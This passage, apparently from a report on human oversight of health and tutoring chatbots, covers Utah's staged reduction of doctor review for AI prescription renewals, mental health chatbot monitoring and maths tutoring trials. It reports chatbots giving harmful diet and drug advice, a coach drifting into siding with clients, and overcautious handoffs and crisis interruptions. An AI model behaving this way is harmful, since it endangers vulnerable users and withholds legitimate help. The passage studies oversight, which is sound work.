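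Doctors also leave things out. Wu and colleagues had 101 American generalist doctors write plans for six cases each, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but doctors using GPT-5.4 still scored below many of the AI systems alone. They sent it fewer than two messages per case on average and often ignored good suggestions. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's answers, because the doctors and the model tended to miss different things.

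This favours g-AMIE's design, because a doctor editing a draft keeps every suggestion they don't delete, instead of having to copy each good one into their own plan. But editing doesn't encourage the doctor to think of steps that neither the chatbot nor the patient has mentioned. To counter this, the doctor could write down the three or four most important steps before opening the draft. A less demanding remedy is to ask the doctor after each conversation whether essential questions were missing, as Alan's review form does, so that the doctor at least has to consider it.

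A second model could also look for omissions, so that a doctor could judge a short list of possible ones instead of searching unaided. Wu and colleagues found that having one model revise another's answer could reduce errors if the final reviewer was a strong model. Combining models from different companies worked better than having a model review its own work, presumably because different companies' models are less likely to miss the same errors.

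### The doctor's minutes

Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60 percent of the time doctors had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study. Neither the Boston study nor Alan's trial measured whether doctors saved time. The table therefore uses an assumed length of 20 minutes for both a normal consultation and a patient's chat with AMIE.

| | Doctor's work without the chatbot | Doctor's work with it | Difference per consultation |
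|---|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 20 minutes | 12 minutes of review, plus 1.3 minutes on average for follow-up consultations | 6.7 minutes saved |
| Mo | Writing every reply | Rating about four replies, reviewing the conversation and writing to the patient | Unknown |
| AMIE in Boston | 20 minutes | 20 minutes of watching, a talk with the patient and the usual appointment | More than 20 minutes spent |

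In 4 of the 60 g-AMIE cases, the doctor asked for a follow-up consultation instead of sending the message. If each follow-up takes another 20 minutes, this adds an average of 1.3 minutes per case, and the saving falls from 40 percent to a third. A doctor with eight hours for consultations could then deal with 36 patients instead of 24.

That is a large gain, but it could easily shrink. The comparison is with a typed consultation, and people speak faster than they type. If the doctor could deal with the same patient in 13 minutes by phone, g-AMIE would save no time. A doctor who spent five extra minutes thinking through the case before reading the draft would catch more omissions but lose three-quarters of the time saved. Shortening g-AMIE's notes might be the easiest improvement, since they were long and took slightly more time to review than notes written by people.

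Alan's trial of Mo reports how long patients waited, but not how long doctors worked. Patients who chatted only with a doctor typically waited 4.8 minutes for each reply, but a doctor may deal with several patients in that time. If each rating takes 30 seconds, and the final review and message take three minutes, a conversation with Mo takes about five minutes of a doctor's time. Mo saves time only where the doctor would otherwise have spent longer than that. The effect on the whole service would be smaller still, because many conversations never reach Mo. If Alan had offered Mo to every eligible patient and the same share had accepted, it would have handled about 660 of the 1,566 conversations. Patients clearly got faster replies, and Alan may consider that worth paying for even if its doctors are no less busy.

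The Boston arrangement could not save time, because it added a second doctor to every case. Brodeur and colleagues used it to test safety, and it makes sense for a first trial with real patients. Some of the clinic's doctors reported that patients arrived better prepared, but without a comparison group the study couldn't show whether appointments became shorter. A clinic that wanted to use AMIE routinely would have to replace live supervision with a check that takes less of doctors' time once it had enough evidence, as Utah has planned to do by reducing doctors' review of prescription renewals in stages.

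## Utah's staged reduction of doctor review for prescription renewals

Utah's plan covers a chatbot that renews prescriptions a licensed professional has already written. The chatbot comes from Doctronic, an American company that also sells video visits with doctors. At first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. The state intends to switch to checking renewals afterwards, and eventually to check only a sample.

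American law normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe, so Doctronic needed an exemption. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for one company and one product for a limited time, to learn whether the rules should change. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025 and announced it in January 2026.

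### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

Suppose a man in rural Utah takes apixaban, a blood thinner, to prevent a stroke. His prescription has run out and his doctor can't see him for six weeks. He creates a free account with Doctronic and proves his identity through an outside service. The chatbot has to tell him that it is AI and how to complain to the state. He then photographs his pill bottle, and software reads the label and checks that the name on it is his.

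Doctronic next looks him up in Surescripts, a national database of the medicines pharmacies have dispensed. If the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over. Otherwise the chatbot asks why he takes the drug and whether it is working, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests. If his answers fit the guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't change the dose or start a new drug.

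The chatbot also hands a case to a doctor when it is too complex, when information conflicts, or when the patient may be having complications. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system. This will matter more in the later stages, when the pharmacist will be the only professional to see a renewal before the patient takes the drug.

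Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to Medical Economics (2026), and offers a free video visit to patients whose request the AI does not clear. Such a visit normally costs $39. The company says the $4 covers identity checks and retrieving records, which is hard to reconcile with the agreement's promise that patients would pay nothing for verification.

The original list had 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It leaves out controlled substances (drugs with a legally recognised risk of abuse), injections and short courses of antibiotics. The Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says it also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and the memo gives kidney tests for people taking metformin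 as an example of useful information in a health record.

The Office has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills. In May 2026 it also proposed tighter rules for several of the remaining drugs. Before each renewal of apixaban, the chatbot would ask about bruising, bleeding, painkillers and planned surgery, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The patient would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days and then twice a year, with current laboratory results on file.

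### Three stages of review

| Stage | Renewals covered | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 patients in total, as signed; now the first 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, soon after the system issues it |
| 3 | All later renewals | 5 to 10 percent each month |

News reports in January 2026 already described the first threshold as 250 per drug class, but the signed agreement required only 250 patients overall. The Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the Office later changed the contract so that each medication group advances separately and only with the Office's approval. It lists no changes to the later stages. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that doctors check only 10 percent of cases in the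 second stage, but the state's documents require them to check every case.

Doctronic must report to the Office every month how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with the AI, what complaints patients made, and any harm Doctronic knows of. The information on harm is probably the least complete. If the man on apixaban goes to hospital with internal bleeding, neither he nor the hospital has much reason to tell Doctronic.

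The Office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The first term ran until October 2026, and the Office may grant up to two one-year extensions. The agreement does not specify an error rate that would stop the pilot, so the Office must judge when the evidence is bad enough to stop it. The Office's rules are stricter for newer pilots in which AI starts a treatment. Under those rules, a severe injury must be reported within 24 hours and automatically brings back full review by doctors.

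### What 250 clean cases rule out

Suppose doctors review *n* renewals and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. This chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A higher rate would have produced at least one serious error more than 95 percent of the time, so finding none rules out rates above about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence, though lower rates remain possible.

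With 250 clean cases, 3/*n* is 1.2 percent. One of Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. The table shows what different numbers of clean cases would mean for 20,000 renewals.

| Clean cases | Highest error rate not ruled out | Serious errors in 20,000 renewals at that rate | Chance of having seen an error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals |
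|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 240 | 22% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 48 | 71% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 95% |

The figure of 240 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But if the system makes a grave mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, a review of 250 will probably find none, and 20,000 renewals would contain about 20. An error rate of 1 percent might be tolerable for a hay fever tablet, while even one in 1,000 may be too many for a blood thinner.

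Requiring 250 prescriptions in each group is a clear improvement, because a good record on vitamins no longer helps blood thinners move to the next stage. But a group can still contain very different drugs. The drug list puts the hay fever tablet cetirizine in the same class as prednisone, a steroid that can raise blood sugar and weaken bones. If the review groups follow those classes, 250 renewals could include very few for prednisone.

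The new rule also counts prescriptions, whereas the original counted patients. Five renewals of the same drug by one patient give the state less information than renewals by five different people. The formula also assumes that the system stays the same. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. Such a change could be sensible, but doctors' earlier checks would then be weaker evidence about the new version.

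Checking renewals after they are issued can still reveal errors. If 20 of 20,000 renewals contain a serious error, a random 10 percent sample has an 88 percent chance of including at least one, so the state would probably learn that the problem exists. But the sample would include only about two of the 20 on average, and it would not lead to corrections for the other 18 patients. A monthly check may also come in time to help a patient with a 90-day supply, but too late for one who has already had a bleed.

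### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare reports the first published results, which cover five months in which doctors checked everything. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. For the rest, the first doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97 percent of cases.

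Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended 72 renewals. The first doctor approved about 66 of these and the second approved about 4 more, while neither approved the remaining 2 or so. The AI passed the other 28 requests to a doctor, who considered about 9 of those handoffs overly cautious. Without review before sending, all 72 renewals would have gone to a pharmacy, including the 2 or so that neither doctor approved.

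Those two renewals were not necessarily dangerous. The Office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents and rates the disagreements up to then as "minor-to-moderate" risk at most. But the doctors worked for Doctronic and the sample was small. The 97 percent figure is also generous because it counts a case as a success if either doctor approved it.

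According to State of Utah slides for the medical board, doctors agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. This suggests some of the disagreement with the AI reflects differences between doctors rather than mistakes by the AI. The similar agreement rates do not show that the renewals were safe, because two doctors who see the same incomplete information can both approve the same bad renewal. An independent evaluation has begun.

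The agreement lists how often doctors agree with the system as a benchmark but sets no figure that Doctronic must reach. Utah did set figures in a later pilot with Legion Health, whose system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's system in more than 98 percent of the first 250 cases and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. Doctronic's rates of 91 and 97 percent would both miss the first threshold, although the two systems handle different drugs.

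### Missed doses and missing records

The company and the state argue that the current system also harms people. Estimates in the Office's memo link missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and to $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable costs. New patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, and renewing a prescription within minutes could keep some of them on their medicine.

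The national figures are a poor guide to how much of this harm the chatbot can prevent. People also stop taking medicine because they have side effects or forget. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but that figure includes people who can't afford their medicine, and a quicker renewal won't help them much. The Office had no robust evidence of benefits after three months, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

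In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. They objected that the state had told them about the pilot only after it launched, and that every renewal requires a new clinical decision. They warned that without one, patients could stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that patients' circumstances have often changed after six months, and gave the example of someone on a blood thinner who develops a stomach ulcer. The American Medical Association has also warned that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes".

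In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the state refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason to let the first stage continue, but it did not settle whether the later stages would be safe, since they gradually remove that review. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

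The most difficult objection to reducing doctor review is that the chatbot and the reviewing doctor can both lack the same information. A dispensing record shows which drugs a patient collected, but not laboratory results, blood pressure or a new diagnosis. If a man on apixaban, a blood thinner, has started buying ibuprofen for his knee, his risk of bleeding rises, but his Surescripts dispensing record won't show the ibuprofen. The chatbot asks about other medicines, but he may not think of ibuprofen as one. A doctor who then reads the conversation may also approve the renewal without knowing about the ibuprofen, and the case will count as agreement between the doctor and the chatbot.

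The Office considered requiring either access to the patient's health record or a free video visit. It recommended that Doctronic offer both, let patients decline, and record their reasons. It argued that a strict rule would add little safety, since the drug list already leaves out the drugs for which a full record matters most, and that the pilot would produce useful data. It also said a strict rule could exclude some of the people who most need the service, since by one estimate 22 percent of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider. Patients without a regular provider are also the least likely to have another doctor who would notice a bad renewal.

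The memo also points out that ordinary renewals are often less thorough than the board's letter suggests. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah's pharmacists may issue emergency refills from the dispensing record alone. This is a fair point, since the chatbot should not have to be better than an ideal doctor. But an emergency refill is a short-term measure, and the Office itself concedes that missing information matters most in long-term treatment.

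Outside security testers found potential weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. The Office replied that the safeguards greatly limit the risk to ordinary users and block controlled substances.

### Who answers for a bad renewal

Every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor, which gives the pharmacist someone to contact but does not mean the doctor examined the case. The licensing division agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, provided they had no direct contact with the patient.

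Patients keep their right to sue. The Office requires companies in its prescribing pilots to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or to self-insure, and Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* confirms that the company has a policy. Doctronic's terms of service at first included a clause saying the company could not "be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and it now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

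Federal law is less settled. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, reports that some experts think Doctronic needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. Doctronic considers its system part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell the Associated Press whether it had sought the agency's permission.

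### New pilots in Utah and interest elsewhere

Doctronic was still in the first stage in August 2026, but Utah had approved more pilots by October. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists three, which cover further prescription refills, care plans for pelvic floor therapy and first prescriptions for acne. The acne system, from Nolla Health, can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. Two doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage, and the system must catch every patient it is not allowed to treat, such as anyone who is pregnant.

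No other state appears to have approved a comparable renewal chatbot yet. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, which has a programme for relaxing rules. Delaware and Texas also have such programmes, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services directly, which would give companies a permanent route to approval rather than a temporary exemption like Utah's.

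## Staff monitoring of mental health chatbots

Someone who tells a mental health chatbot at midnight that life feels hopeless expects a reply within seconds, so deployers tend to let the software answer at once and have staff read the conversation later. How much staff read, and how soon, varies widely. Hardly anyone seems to have been checking the chatbot involved in the best-known failure.

### Tessa's diet advice

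In early 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) decided to close its helpline after more than 20 years. The helpline's volunteers learned by email that NEDA would turn to Tessa, a chatbot it called a "moderated, fully automated resource". NEDA later said it had not meant to suggest that Tessa could offer the same human connection.

Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa that May. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that she asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders, and that it soon gave her a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit. She sent screenshots to NEDA, which took Tessa down within 24 hours.

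Tessa's original software could not have written that advice. The psychologists who built it gave it only prewritten replies because they did not think AI was ready for people with eating disorders, and they tested that version in research. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa free of charge, upgraded its systems and added a question-and-answer feature that could compose new replies. After that, the research on the old version was no longer evidence that Tessa was safe. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, says NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says that nobody told NEDA about it and that NEDA would have refused.

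As far as the public record shows, complaints rather than routine checks exposed Tessa's faults. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorders charity sent screenshots in which Tessa recommended fruit over "unhealthy" snacks. Cass quickly removed that text, and early in 2023 it dealt with another answer that NEDA had reported. Two warnings in a few months were a good reason to start reading conversations regularly.

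Rauws says the advice about snacks came from the prewritten replies. The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original team, denies that her team wrote it. Prewritten replies can also do harm, but an expert can at least read all of them before launch.

A standard content filter would probably have missed both pieces of advice. As Maxwell pointed out, weight-loss tips may sound harmless to most people but can fuel an eating disorder, so staff who read the conversations have to know what kind of people use the chatbot.

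### Therabot, with staff reading every reply

Staff read every reply in the trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot that a Dartmouth College laboratory has been developing since 2019. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot on their phones and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four.

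The researchers measured depression with a questionnaire on which the worst possible score is 27. After four weeks, the average score had fallen by 6.13 points among Therabot users and 2.63 points among people on the waiting list, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a summary on a health research website. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.93 and 4.22 points. The average fall among Therabot users exceeded the five points that clinicians generally count as meaningful. But the waiting list's improvement suggests that about two-fifths of the users' gain in the first four weeks would have happened without the chatbot.

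Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports reductions of 51 percent in depression symptoms, 31 percent in anxiety and 19 percent in concerns related to eating disorders. These percentages seem to describe only the Therabot users, so they include improvement that would have happened without the chatbot.

The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it can't show whether Therabot works as well as a therapist. Participants also knew which group they were in, about 27 percent of them were already having other treatment, and people who answer an advertisement for an AI therapist are probably more open to one than most people. Still, the benefit was substantial for people whose alternative was to wait.

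In the Therabot study, trained staff checked each reply after the chatbot had sent it and contacted the participant if the reply was inappropriate. Staff stepped in 15 times because of concerns about a participant's safety and 13 times to correct the chatbot. The chatbot did not necessarily cause the safety concerns, since some people with depression will have a crisis during any eight-week period.

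Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,600 in total. If Therabot replied once to each message, staff corrected about one reply in 2,100. Staff intervened 28 times among 106 people, or about once for every four participants, though fewer people may have been involved because some could have needed help more than once. When people send a chatbot this many messages, a low error rate per message can still mean that many users need help.

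Staff monitored every Therabot user in the trial, so the results are evidence for the chatbot and staff monitoring together. The researchers warn that generative chatbots without clinicians' oversight can become dangerous to people in a crisis.

The argument for using mental health chatbots is that there are too few therapists. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider in the United States. If those 1,600 people used Therabot, the chatbot in the trial, as much as the participants did, staff would have about 416,000 replies to read. At ten seconds each, this would take nearly 1,160 hours, or about four people working full-time for eight weeks. That is far less work than giving 1,600 people therapy, but it would still take a lot of staff time for a service meant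 to make up for a lack of staff.

### Grow Therapy's coach

Grow Therapy, an American company that connects clients with more than 25,000 licensed clinicians, has its clinicians read only selected conversations between clients and its AI "coach". Clients use the coach between therapy sessions to reflect and practise skills. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company oversaw 352,649 of these conversations over about ten months. Three of the five authors work for Grow, another advises it, and the fifth collaborates with it on research, so this is the company's own account of its safeguards.

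The first safeguards are preventive. Psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which tell it not to diagnose, recommend medicines, guide clients through trauma or handle a crisis. Before each update, software simulates a client in long conversations with the coach. In one, the client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals taking more than the prescribed dose of a medicine, which a check of each message alone could miss. Another language model then scores the coach's performance, and clinicians compare some of those scores with their own.

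In real-time monitoring, each message from a client goes to two language models at once. One drafts the coach's reply while the other looks for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence by a partner or a medical emergency. If it finds none, the client receives the reply. If the concern is mild, the coach asks about the client's safety and suggests sources of help. If it is serious, the software pauses the conversation, shows the number of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access to the coach.

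This handoff is better than most chatbots can offer, because the alert goes to someone who knows the client. But a therapist may not see an alert sent at 2 a.m. until hours later, and during that time the chatbot has stopped responding and the client has only a phone number.

The last safeguard is continuing evaluation by clinicians. A language model scores every conversation, and clinicians read some of them, starting with safety incidents. They also read more of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations, plus a random sample of unflagged ones. Other deployers address the risk of long conversations with session limits or break reminders.

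The clinicians' reading led to at least two changes. They noticed that the safety model was unnecessarily sending people with panic symptoms to crisis services, so the company adjusted the model's thresholds. Scult and colleagues report that unnecessary interruptions fell without any loss in the detection of real danger, but they give no figures for either. Such interruptions matter because a client whose conversation stops after they describe a panic attack may say less next time.

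The clinicians also found that the coach too readily took the client's side in disputes with other people. It retained much of the earlier conversation, and over many turns it increasingly adopted the client's view. The coach's scores for this problem improved after the company shortened its memory. A reviewer who approved one reply at a time might never have noticed the problem, since each reply could seem kind and reasonable by itself. However, the shorter memory may lose information that would have helped the coach understand the client later.

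Scult and colleagues also report that clients' language became more positive or hopeful in 62 percent of conversations, as judged by a language model. But people often feel better after talking to anyone. In the company's own white paper, *Responsible AI in mental health*, Ramotar, Scult and colleagues (2026) call such results "early signals, not clinical proof".

### Whether clinicians could read everything

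Scult and colleagues argue that having a clinician review every output doesn't work at scale and may even make a chatbot less safe, because people are poor at watching for rare events. They write that even highly motivated people struggle to stay vigilant for more than 30 minutes. Better AI makes the task harder, since a reviewer who seldom finds an error will pay less attention.

Their source for the 30-minute limit is *Researches on the Measurement of Human Performance*, a 1950 report by the psychologist Norman Mackworth. In Mackworth's best-known experiment, people watched a pointer move around a dial and had to notice its occasional double jumps. Reading about somebody's troubles is less monotonous, so the limit may not apply. An employer can also schedule breaks and check readers' attention with planted errors. The research is a good reason not to have one clinician read hundreds of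 conversations in a row, but a weaker argument against dividing them among many clinicians.

Cost is a separate objection, but Grow could have somebody read every conversation after it ends if it were willing to pay. If each conversation takes two minutes to read, 350,000 of them would take about 11,700 hours, or roughly seven clinicians working full-time for ten months. At $60 an hour, this would cost $700,000, or $2 per conversation. If all 25,000 clinicians in Grow's network shared the reading, each would spend 28 minutes on it over the whole period. Approving every reply before the client sees it would be much less practical, because clients would have to wait for each one and clinicians would have to work through the night.

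Reading a random sample of conversations takes staff far less time than reading them all. Suppose a fault occurs in one of every 1,000 conversations. As with Utah's prescription renewals, a sample of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one example, and reading that sample would take about 100 hours. If readers notice only half of the examples they see, the chance of catching at least one falls to 78 percent.

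Grow improves on random sampling by choosing conversations that are more likely to contain problems. Clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations that the automated scoring had flagged as in the others. The benefit depends on how many conversations the scoring flags. If it flags 10 percent, those contain only about 31 percent of all the poor conversations, because the unflagged group is so much larger. Clinicians therefore need the random sample of unflagged conversations, which is their only routine way to discover what the scoring misses.

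But sampling can do little to protect a particular person in danger. In the example, about 350 of the 350,000 conversations contain the fault, and the random sample includes about three of them. If the fault is that the safety model misses a certain way of talking about suicide, the company will probably learn of it and correct it for later clients. But nobody will have read the other 347 or so conversations, and a clinician may not read the three in the sample until days after they took place.

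Reading every conversation would not solve this unless staff did so within minutes. A clinic could have a doctor watch every chat live, as the Boston clinic did with AMIE, but Brodeur and colleagues excluded mental health complaints because nobody had yet validated AMIE for them. At the scale of Grow's coach, a person in crisis depends on software to recognise the danger immediately and on someone being available to take over.

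### ChatGPT Health's crisis messages

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance directly to the public. When a user seems to be at risk of suicide, it is supposed to show a "Help is available" banner linking to the 988 lifeline. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the banner with written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex.

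One case described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 versions that gave only the patient's symptoms and history. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, it appeared in none. The results were irrelevant to the danger, but adding them somehow stopped the safeguard from working. A developer who tested only the versions without laboratory results would have found no failures.

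The researchers then tried more descriptions of suicidal thoughts, 14 in all, and the banner appeared for only four. Only one of six descriptions in which the person had a method in mind triggered it, and it appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes Girish Nadkarni, one of the senior researchers, who called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk".

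Apart from the banner, ChatGPT Health always advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in the case of the 27-year-old, which the researchers counted as acceptable. But a person in immediate danger needs somebody to talk to right away, and ChatGPT Health has no therapist to alert if the banner fails.

The same study made headlines for a different result, that ChatGPT Health gave insufficiently urgent advice in 52 percent of emergencies. Of those 33 errors, 28 involved a worsening asthma attack and 5 involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies.

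The prompt format may also have affected the result, because the researchers told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four emergency cases to six other models in several formats. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in Australia.

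| Who ran the test | Models | Format | Emergencies given insufficiently urgent advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | Structured case, answer by letter, 16 versions | 52% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Six other models | Structured case, answer by letter, one version | 17% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Six other models | Patient's own style, free answer | 50% |
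| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Six other models | Patient's own style, answer by letter | 21% |

All the free answers that counted as errors told the patient to get care the same day, which makes the 50 percent figure much less alarming. Many answers also depended on something the patient was asked to check and report back, which a single-message test can't follow up. Newer models may do better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that ChatGPT-5.5 gave insufficiently urgent advice in 4 of 50 high-risk responses to respiratory cases, compared with 11 of 50 for Grok 4.1.

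The 52 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health mishandles emergencies. The crisis banner result is harder to dismiss, because one can tell whether the banner appeared without interpreting an answer. But that result comes from artificial messages at one point in time, and OpenAI may have changed the safeguard since.

### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

Illinois restricts AI's role in therapy instead of relying on staff to monitor it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, which the governor signed in August 2025, lets only licensed professionals provide therapy to the public. They may use AI for paperwork and to draft treatment plans that they then review and approve. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself, communicate with clients therapeutically or "detect emotions or mental states". Each violation can bring a fine of up to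 $10,000.

Supporters argue that nobody vets chatbots the way states vet therapists. In *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, published by IGPA, a public policy institute at the University of Illinois, the law scholar points out that chatbots are designed to keep a conversation going and may reinforce harmful thoughts by mirroring the user. She cites a chatbot that advised a fictional recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine. State representative Bob Morgan said in Engadget's *Illinois is the first state to ban AI therapists* that people in crisis had turned to AI without knowing it and that it had pushed them towards dangerous behaviour. The state's licensing department, IDFPR, made a similar case in *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025).

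Critics question the motive and effect of the Illinois law. AEI, a free-market think tank, notes that the governor also wanted to protect the jobs of the state's therapists, and doubts that the state can enforce the law. Ash, an AI therapy app, blocked users in Illinois and told them that the law was meant for unregulated chatbots but left them free to operate, according to Fortune (2025). Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Marketplace (2025) that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state laws because they would be more uniform and specific.

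Ash has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is strong. The law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, which covers general chatbots no matter how many people confide in them. Somebody in Illinois who can't afford a therapist may therefore lose access to a service like Therabot, where staff read every reply, and turn to a general chatbot that nobody monitors.

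The rule against detecting mental states could also reduce safety. Read literally, it would stop a therapist from using a system like Grow's, in which software looks for suicidal thoughts and raises an alert. The legislators presumably meant to prevent automated diagnosis, but the text makes no exception for a crisis.

The ban does prevent some harm. Therapy apps with no clinical staff behind them can no longer operate legally in Illinois, and users can't easily tell those apps from well-supervised ones. A law could instead require staff monitoring of conversations, an independent test of crisis detection and a working handoff. This would preserve more of the benefit, but the state would have to inspect each safeguard, which is harder than banning the apps. Seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots by November 2026, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026).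 Illinois's ban might not have covered Tessa, which NEDA promoted as a "prevention resource" rather than as therapy.

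## Hints and tutor approval in two maths tutoring trials

Chatbots that give medical or legal information do harm mainly when they are wrong, but a maths tutoring chatbot can also do harm by giving correct answers. A pupil who copies an answer misses the practice the exercise was meant to provide, so many tutoring chatbots give only hints. In 2023, researchers compared a hint-only chatbot with an unrestricted one at a Turkish high school. In a second trial, at five British schools in 2025, the chatbot also gave hints, but a human tutor approved each message before the pupil saw it.

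### Hints and full answers in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) followed nearly a thousand pupils who practised maths problems and later took an exam without AI. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about fifty classes in the ninth to eleventh grades took part in four 90-minute sessions.

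One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with different instructions. An early version of the study, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, explains that these instructions contained the solution to each problem and the mistakes pupils commonly make, with input from teachers. They told the model to give hints in small steps and never the entire solution. (The chatbot for CS50, Harvard's introductory programming course, also gives hints.)

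| | Practice problems, compared with the textbook group | Exam without AI, compared with the textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

These differences are relative to the textbook group. If that group had solved 30 of every 100 practice problems and scored 60 on the exam, pupils with GPT Base would have solved about 44 and scored 50, and pupils with GPT Tutor would have solved about 68 and scored roughly 60. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought both chatbots had worked very well.

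Edutopia reports that about a third of pupils' interactions with the unrestricted chatbot were some version of "What is the answer?" The hint-only rule made that request much less useful and prevented most of the harm, but pupils learned no more with it than they would have from a textbook. A likely reason is that each hint still spares pupils a small part of the thinking, such as choosing the next step, which they have to do themselves in an exam.

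GPT Tutor was told not to give full answers, but it was also given the correct solutions, while GPT Base had to solve each problem itself and could get it wrong. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of withholding answers from the effect of better information. A school that copied the rule but not the teachers' material might get a worse result.

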